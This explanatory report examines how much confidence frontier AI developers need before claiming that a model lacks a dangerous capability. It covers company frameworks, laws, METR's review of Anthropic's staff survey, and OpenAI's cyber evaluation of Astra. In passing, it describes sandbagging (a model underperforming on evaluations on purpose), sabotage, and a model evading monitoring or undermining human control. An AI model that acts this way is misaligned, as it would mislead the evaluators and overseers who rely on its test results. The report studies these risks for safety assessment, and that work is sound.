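# How confident should a claim be that a frontier AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

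## What does it mean to say a model is below a capability threshold?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. For each ability, the company sets in advance a level, called the capability threshold, at which it promises stronger safeguards. A company makes a below-threshold claim when it states that a model has not reached that level. It can then release the model to the public without the stronger safeguards. If it does so and the claim is wrong, the public gets a dangerous model without the protection the company thought necessary.

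### Frameworks and their if-then structure

Companies set out the thresholds and promises in a document that most people in the field call a frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company piloted such a document that September. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Companies write these frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as the Centre for the Governance of AI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

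The core of a framework is a conditional promise. In a typical example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer promises to add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer uses tests, called evaluations, to decide whether the condition holds.

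OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold called High for biology. A model reaches it when it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the area) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, over and above what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls of a set standard, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. The High threshold for cybersecurity has two routes: the model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or it automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. Here OpenAI adds a further requirement, safeguards against the model itself acting against instructions, before large-scale use inside the company. Above each High threshold sits a Critical one, at which development halts until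 OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. (OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).)

The evaluation starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. An internal committee reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attempts by human experts or a laboratory study. The preset score is different from the threshold itself, which concerns what somebody could do in the world with the model's help. A test measures something close to that, and the committee has to infer the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, concludes in its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety that a single evaluation is unlikely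 to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also finds that every member company's biological threshold depends on a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so each company has to judge how much help counts. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is above the threshold.

### The four outcomes of an evaluation

If we ignore that vagueness and treat the threshold as sharp, the model is either above or below it, and the evaluators conclude one or the other.

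| | Model is in fact above | Model is in fact below |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators conclude "above"** | Correct: the company protects a model that needs it | False positive: the company protects a model that does not need it |
| **Evaluators conclude "below"** | False negative: the company releases a dangerous model without the safeguards | Correct: the company releases a harmless model without the safeguards |

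A false positive wastes money and time and damages goodwill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some idea of how much. For Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release for several weeks and warned users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct link to cybersecurity. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. These measures provided some protection because Astra was above the threshold, but after a false positive they would impose the same burden with no benefit. However, that burden falls on the company and its customers, who notice it at once and have good reason to ask for another test. If that test clears the model, the company can lift the safeguards.

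A false negative is more dangerous than a false positive, partly because it has none of these built-in corrections. The harm falls mostly on outsiders, and nobody has much reason to look again until something goes wrong. The harm can also be far greater. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

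A company has to weigh false negatives against false alarms, because it could eliminate false negatives by declaring every model above every threshold, but its thresholds would then no longer distinguish one model from another. OpenAI says it aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of models truly above the threshold that the evaluation catches, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of "above" verdicts that are correct. Lowering the score a given test requires for an "above" verdict improves recall but usually worsens precision, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one dangerous model.

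### Three quantities that people confuse

When a company says it is confident that a model is safe, it may have any of three numbers in mind. The first is the probability that someone is harmed because of the model. The second is the error probability, which is the probability that a model claimed to be below the threshold is actually above it. Confidence in the claim is one minus this probability. The third is the statistical confidence level, such as the 95% in "95% confidence interval", which is the long-run proportion of intervals computed by a given method that contain the true value. An invented model, Larch, shows how much these numbers can differ.

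Suppose a company gives the model Larch 100 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, having decided that 60 correct answers would suggest a model has reached the biological threshold. Larch gets 42, and the analysts report a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 52, which is entirely below 60. The 95% means that if they repeatedly drew fresh questions of the same kind, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain Larch's true score. The interval accounts for luck in the draw of questions, but not for poor prompting or the chance that troubleshooting questions are a poor guide to whether Larch can help a novice build a weapon. The company's biologists worry about both, and put the probability that Larch is above the threshold at 30%. They are therefore only 70% confident that Larch is below the threshold, even though the interval has a 95% confidence level.

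Now suppose the company offers Larch only to forty vetted laboratories, and that even if Larch is above the threshold, the chance of someone in those laboratories using it for a catastrophic attack within a year is 1 in 100,000. The claim that Larch is below the threshold still has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the probability that it is wrong and such an attack follows within the year is 0.3 × 0.00001, or 3 in a million.

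A year later the company has tested Larch far more thoroughly, and the error probability is down to 1%. On the strength of this it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. If Larch is above the threshold after all, the chance of an attack within a year is now, say, 1 in 50. That gives 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. The claim has become thirty times less likely to be wrong, and the probability of catastrophe through a mistake has gone up nearly seventyfold. (These sums leave out any harm that Larch could do while truly below the threshold, which need not be zero.)

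The analysts choose the confidence level. They could have reported the original result as a 50% interval, from 39 to 45, without changing Larch or anyone's exposure to it.

A fourth number, the false-negative rate, is easy to mistake for the error probability. The false-negative rate is the share of capable models that a test would miss. The error probability is the chance that a claim about one particular model is wrong, so it also depends on how probable it was, before testing, that the model was dangerous.

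### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept, and takes its examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

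A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Compute is easy to measure and developers know it early, but it is a crude guide to danger because some small models may have harmful abilities and some large ones may have none. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore recommends it at best as a first filter.

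Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. Capabilities track danger better than compute does, and a company can test for a capability more easily than it can estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are sounder in principle but consider present risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Few companies seem to have taken the first step, since frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Without that figure, a company whose threshold is "meaningful assistance to novices" can't work out from it how sure it must be that a model is below, the way an aircraft engineer can work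 backwards from a risk of one in a billion to how reliable each part has to be.

### What the wording commits a company to

Companies rarely attach a probability to the claim that a model is below a capability threshold. They use standard phrases instead, and these differ in strength more than a casual reader might think.

"We found no evidence of the capability" means that someone ran some tests and they didn't reveal the capability. The statement could be true after five careless questions or a year of expert work. OpenAI's rules allow the committee to conclude that a model lacks the capability when the model scores below the thresholds on automated tests. That is a claim about the model itself, and it is only as reliable as the tests' ability to detect the capability if the model had it.

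Someone who says "we have ruled it out" is vouching for the tests as well as the results, and so is claiming that the probability of error is low, even without giving a number. If the capability turns up six months later, that claim was false, but "we found no evidence" is still true.

A company that says "we cannot rule it out" is conceding that a below-threshold claim would be too likely to be wrong to act on. It is not claiming that the model has the capability. The phrase doesn't specify how likely the error is, so a cautious company might use it when the chance is 5% and a reluctant one when it is 80%. In current practice, saying it commits the company to taking precautions. Several developers said in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that they applied heightened safeguards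 on that basis.

Saying that a model has a capability requires positive evidence, but a few well-documented successes can be enough, whereas no number of failures quite proves that a model lacks the capability. Once a company concludes that its model has the capability, it must apply the full safeguards from then on, with no prospect that a better test will remove that obligation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, stated that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet it. OpenAI had already paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security controls, when its position was still "cannot rule out".

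A company can also take precautions without claiming anything about a model. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). No test result could show this to be false, because it is a planning assumption.

### Elicitation, safety buffers and safety cases

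The main reason to distrust a low score is that the testers may not have brought out the model's full capability. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, software tools, extra computation and further training. OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve. It tests at the highest settings, with the best available tools, on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it considers further training if it plans to release the weights. The difference between the measured performance and what the model could do with better elicitation is called the elicitation gap. Part of the gap may come from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on the evaluation. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. But a claim that a model is below a threshold puts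 an upper bound on its capability, so it needs evidence besides the score.

A safety buffer is a margin between the test result that triggers action and the threshold itself. Google DeepMind's framework has similar "alert thresholds" for tests meant to give early warning. If 60 right answers would put Larch at the biological threshold, its developer might act at 45. Larch's score of 42 would then be below the trigger, though its interval extends above 45. The buffer has to be wide enough to cover both the elicitation gap and any progress before the next test. That progress can be fast. Axios reported that OpenAI's models went from 27% on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76% in November.

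The other is argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A case, or part of one, that holds that the model cannot do the harmful thing is called an inability argument. OpenAI was relying on one when it wrote in April 2025 that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for the same kind of reasoning about sabotage by AI systems: while the risk is merely plausible, a developer's case may rely heavily on what the systems cannot do, but as the risk becomes harder to exclude, the developer will probably have to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the systems tend to behave. If the below-threshold claim is wrong, an inability argument on its own fails completely, but a case that also includes working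 safeguards may still hold.

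## How much confidence do company frameworks and laws require?

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each publish a framework, but none has set a maximum error probability for the claim that a model is below a threshold. A company could release a model without breaking its own rules whether it was 99% sure or only 60% sure that the model was below the threshold. The frameworks still set a kind of standard of proof through their rules on how hard the company must test, how much room it must leave for error, who decides, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

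### Anthropic's move from numbers to arguments

Anthropic initially set numerical requirements. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and a model was supposed to remain below the threshold even after a sixfold increase. Anthropic retested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so at its next test, a model that truly had the full buffer would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

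The 1% measures effort, which evaluators can use badly, and the sixfold buffer measures distance in compute, so neither is a probability of error. The buffer protects people only if someone can predict what a model with six times the compute could do. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy updates that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". For that reason, it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, partly because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

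In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both numbers. Version 2.0 required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of results from tests chosen in advance. Evaluators had to match the effort they expected from adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that new research could make a fixed method obsolete, and that preset tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic considered the science of evaluations "not currently mature enough" to say precisely how large the buffer should be.

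The new rule was stricter in one respect. A low score on a preset test was no longer enough, and the company had to give positive reasons for believing that the model was well short of the threshold. But Anthropic never said how far "sufficiently far" was, so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the company's case was too weak.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. GovAI notes that the old policy had two thresholds for AI research, one for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress, and that the new policy kept only the second. That threshold is higher, so it is easier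 to be sure that a model is below it. Anthropic's own employees judged the evidence. GovAI reports that one of the company's reasons for the rewrite was that crossing a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

Version 3.4, of July 2026, centers on what Anthropic calls a "strong argument". For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Unlike the affirmative case of 2024, which concerned the model's distance from a threshold, the strong argument concerns the danger that remains after the model has passed one and safeguards are in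 place.

The strong argument is usually not a binding requirement either. Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to require such an argument, and to delay development until it has one, if two conditions hold: it has or will soon have a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

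Anthropic now requires rather little to support a claim that a model is below a capability threshold. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report discussing whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate.

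The wording of a threshold can also shift the burden of proof. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that its AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. To claim that a model is below this threshold, the company has to show that such sabotage is not plausible. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies only if the company determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. A model with a 20% chance of having the relevant ability would probably cross the sabotage threshold but not the research one.

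### Google's alerts and safety buffer

Google still uses a buffer but has not fixed its size. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Google sets an alert threshold for each. The alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can base the alert on test results, expert judgement or other information, and may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up.

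When a model triggers the alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include resetting the alert. An outsider who has only the published rules can't tell whether a reset sensibly corrects a test that proved too easy or rationalizes ignoring a warning.

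In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use details of its environment. A model reaches the second level when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. As with Anthropic's sabotage threshold, inconclusive evidence is therefore enough for a model to reach this level. But one of Google's critical levels for AI research applies only after a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result.

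Google's rule for accepting risk makes the accuracy of a negative finding especially important. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of these critical levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment because the model "should not possess" the necessary capabilities. Google requires a safety case before external release only if a model reaches a critical level, so its rules don't require anyone to record how likely a negative finding is to be wrong. Yet Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

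### OpenAI's advisers and its second framework

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical for those that open a new route with no ready precedent. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership, judges whether a model has reached either threshold, using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as test scores. The group only advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

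OpenAI makes some allowance for doubt. It applies its Preparedness Framework to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards do not address, and it starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI can find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. But OpenAI has not said how much confidence is needed to find that a model is below a threshold. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly objects that OpenAI generally gives no "level of assurance" for its safeguards and so has not committed itself to much.

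In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the older one sets the bar at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The new document also defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. In cybersecurity and biology, the upper two tiers largely repeat the older document's definitions of High and Critical.

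OpenAI now says that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also documents why it finds the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. This is an improvement because somebody can later check the claim against those conditions.

As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they were. It took this position on Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026. If this were a rule, it would put the burden of proof on the company. But OpenAI describes it as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", which leaves it free to decide otherwise in future cases.

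### Meta's numerical cut-offs

Of the four companies, Meta comes closest to a fixed rule. Under the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, evaluators give a model simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into one lightly defended machine, and allow ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower" and requires no harder tests. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back the planned deployment until it has tested the model on realistic tasks, such as attacking a defended network or finding serious flaws in a large body of real code.

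The cut-off is more cautious than it looks, because a model that fails roughly seven attempts in eight can still trigger the harder tests. Suppose all the challenges in a category are equally hard and the model succeeds on any one attempt with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 0.13.

Outsiders can hold Meta to a rule like this, and the rule settles in advance how to treat a model while the evidence is incomplete. But 75% is a test score, not a level of confidence. Meta doesn't say how often a model capable of a serious attack would score below 75% on the simple challenges, or how many challenges the test needs to distinguish 74% from 76% reliably. Meta assumes that a model that can do the hard tasks will nearly always manage the easy ones. That seems reasonable, but it could be false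 for a model that sandbags, and the error rate can't be known without testing.

In other areas, Meta states its standard in words rather than numbers. It will treat a model as able to evade its monitoring systems if it cannot rule this out "with reasonable confidence", which it does not define. For chemical and biological weapons, it publishes no cut-off for capability, but it gives an example cut-off for safeguards of at least 80% safe responses on a set of dangerous questions, and 40% under typical attempts to bypass them.

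Meta has also changed the measures that follow from a finding. In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, the measure was "Stop" for a model at the critical level and "Do not release" for one at the high level. These are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta has relaxed its main condition for putting a model at these levels too, from one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to one that could "substantially contribute" to it. More models should therefore count as dangerous, but the required measures are weaker. Meta has retreated from its promise to stop, though it also has less incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold.

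### What the law requires

The European Union goes further than any American jurisdiction in regulating the quality of evidence. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to evaluate their models with scientific rigour, which means that results should reflect the model rather than a flaw in the test, carry over to real conditions, and be reproducible. Signatories must elicit capabilities as well as realistic misusers could and minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must also define measurable risk tiers, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin.

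The Code does not fix the size of that margin, but it lists factors the margin should take into account, including under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To account for historical accuracy, a developer would have to ask how often past findings of "below" had turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's tiers, margins and documented justification all follow the Code's vocabulary. METR's (2025) template framework, drawn mainly from the same chapter, also has a place for estimated timelines to higher tiers, which a developer would need in order to judge how long a negative finding will last.

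California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own standard of proof. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds and assesses whether its models have reached them. It must then follow that framework, so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could break. The state can impose fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

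SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tested a model honestly and reasonably concluded that it was below a threshold would probably be exempt even if that conclusion turned out to be wrong. The law sets no limit on how often such honest conclusions may be mistaken.

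New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers would have to submit to tests and hand over information, but they would not have to prove that a model is below any threshold. Anthropic's recommendation that third parties should judge developers' safety arguments would go further, because a developer would have to persuade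 someone other than itself.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

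Two of the criteria bear directly on confidence. The first is whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% on this criterion. OpenAI scored 10% because it defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but didn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. The second is whether a company has justified its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match real attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero. The best developers can thus explain in some detail how they look for a dangerous capability, but none of them has said what chance of harm it would accept if the search missed one.

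The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure whether companies have made written commitments, and not whether those commitments are good or are followed in practice. A company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high. Scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions that the study covered. These limits do not much weaken the finding on risk tolerance, because a company has either published a figure or it has not, and the newer frameworks of the four companies discussed here do not contain one.

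### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, criticised the companies' whole approach in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). A plan to build ever more capable models and add safeguards when tests show they are needed works only if the tests detect the danger in time and the safeguards are ready and effective. A developer that goes ahead with such a plan implies that it is confident of all this, whatever it has said about probabilities.

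The companies have not answered MIRI directly in their frameworks, but they say the science is too immature to supply the missing numbers. Anthropic said this about its buffer, Google says it about AI risk assessment in general, and Meta calls the evaluation of models "a nascent science".

The immaturity of evaluation science is a reason not to require a precise confidence figure, but evaluators can still report a range. Anthropic's sixfold buffer looked rigorous but depended on predictions that nobody could make. A rule demanding 99% confidence would be no better if the people applying it couldn't tell 99% from 90%. If evaluators can't tell whether the chance of error is 2% or 20%, they can say so, and whoever decides on the release can consider whether it would be acceptable at 20%. Immature science also makes a finding that a model is below a threshold less trustworthy, so a company that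 cites immaturity should be slower to act on such a finding. Among current rules, those based on what a company "cannot rule out" come closest to requiring this caution, but they cover only a few of the thresholds.

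## What confidence have companies stated for actual models?

Companies have been no more precise about particular models than in their frameworks. They announce their findings mainly in system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe how the company tested it. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, each covering all its models. In the main decisions of 2025 and 2026, the closest any company came to stating an error probability was "<50% chance", an answer on a questionnaire for Anthropic's staff.

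### Two early warnings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it had not determined that the model needed them. A model needed them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for all its earlier models, and did so again for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day. For Opus 4, Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out. It added classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous content in conversations, and tightened the security around the model's weights.

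That year, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but was still below the critical level. Google thought a revised version might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, was unsure whether its model had already crossed the relevant threshold. Neither company said how likely it was to be wrong.

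### Anthropic's staff survey and METR's review

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". The threshold for this risk is the ability to fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was well short of this threshold because it could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

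Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another test, whose designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out that equivalence. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

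Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether there was a more than 50% chance that better software around the model could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey in detail. One serious flaw was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the probability at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic would have reported the same result even if all 16 respondents had put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff write in any percentage.

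Five of the 16 did not tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting something easier or different, or that they had a lower opinion of the model on reflection. METR pointed out in its original review that one of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed these people hard, but it noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk. If it had questioned the other eleven too, some of them might have changed their answers to imply higher risk.

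The survey's wording may have influenced answers in the same direction. Staff were told at the start that their answers were a main input into ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted, based on its own controlled trials with software developers, that staff could accurately judge how AI affects their work.

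METR also objected to the wider argument. It said that AI progress might accelerate dramatically without full automation if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. It also said that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that models would automate AI research before they automated research in other dangerous fields.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Those months of use came after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have justified the decision to release it. (Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but removed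 nothing from it.)

Anthropic also argued, in a separate report, that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. Its policy would have required this argument if the model had crossed the research threshold then in force. Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so as not to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The argument might still have held if the claim that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold was wrong.

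### How OpenAI settled the question of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

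OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused work that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, contains the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws made public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used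 two previously unknown flaws.

Stronger evidence came from a test by OpenAI's own security experts, who gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, the usual research tools, and the goal of breaking in. They supervised the work but gave no advice. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

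Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 problems in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest problems. Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents. Irregular may also have used a stricter definition of "hardened". Still, a company that had only Irregular's results could honestly have said that it had no evidence of successful attacks on fully hardened systems.

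### Astra's other ratings

OpenAI reached two more cautious conclusions about Astra in biology. It ran four laboratory troubleshooting tests to see whether the model might have reached the High threshold. For each test, it set a score in advance based on how well human experts do.

| Test | Score that would suggest High | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
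| Virology, partly with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Safety training teaches Astra to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers its scores, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each refusal as correct. On the tacit knowledge test, this adjustment alone raises Astra's score from well below the preset threshold to well above it. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

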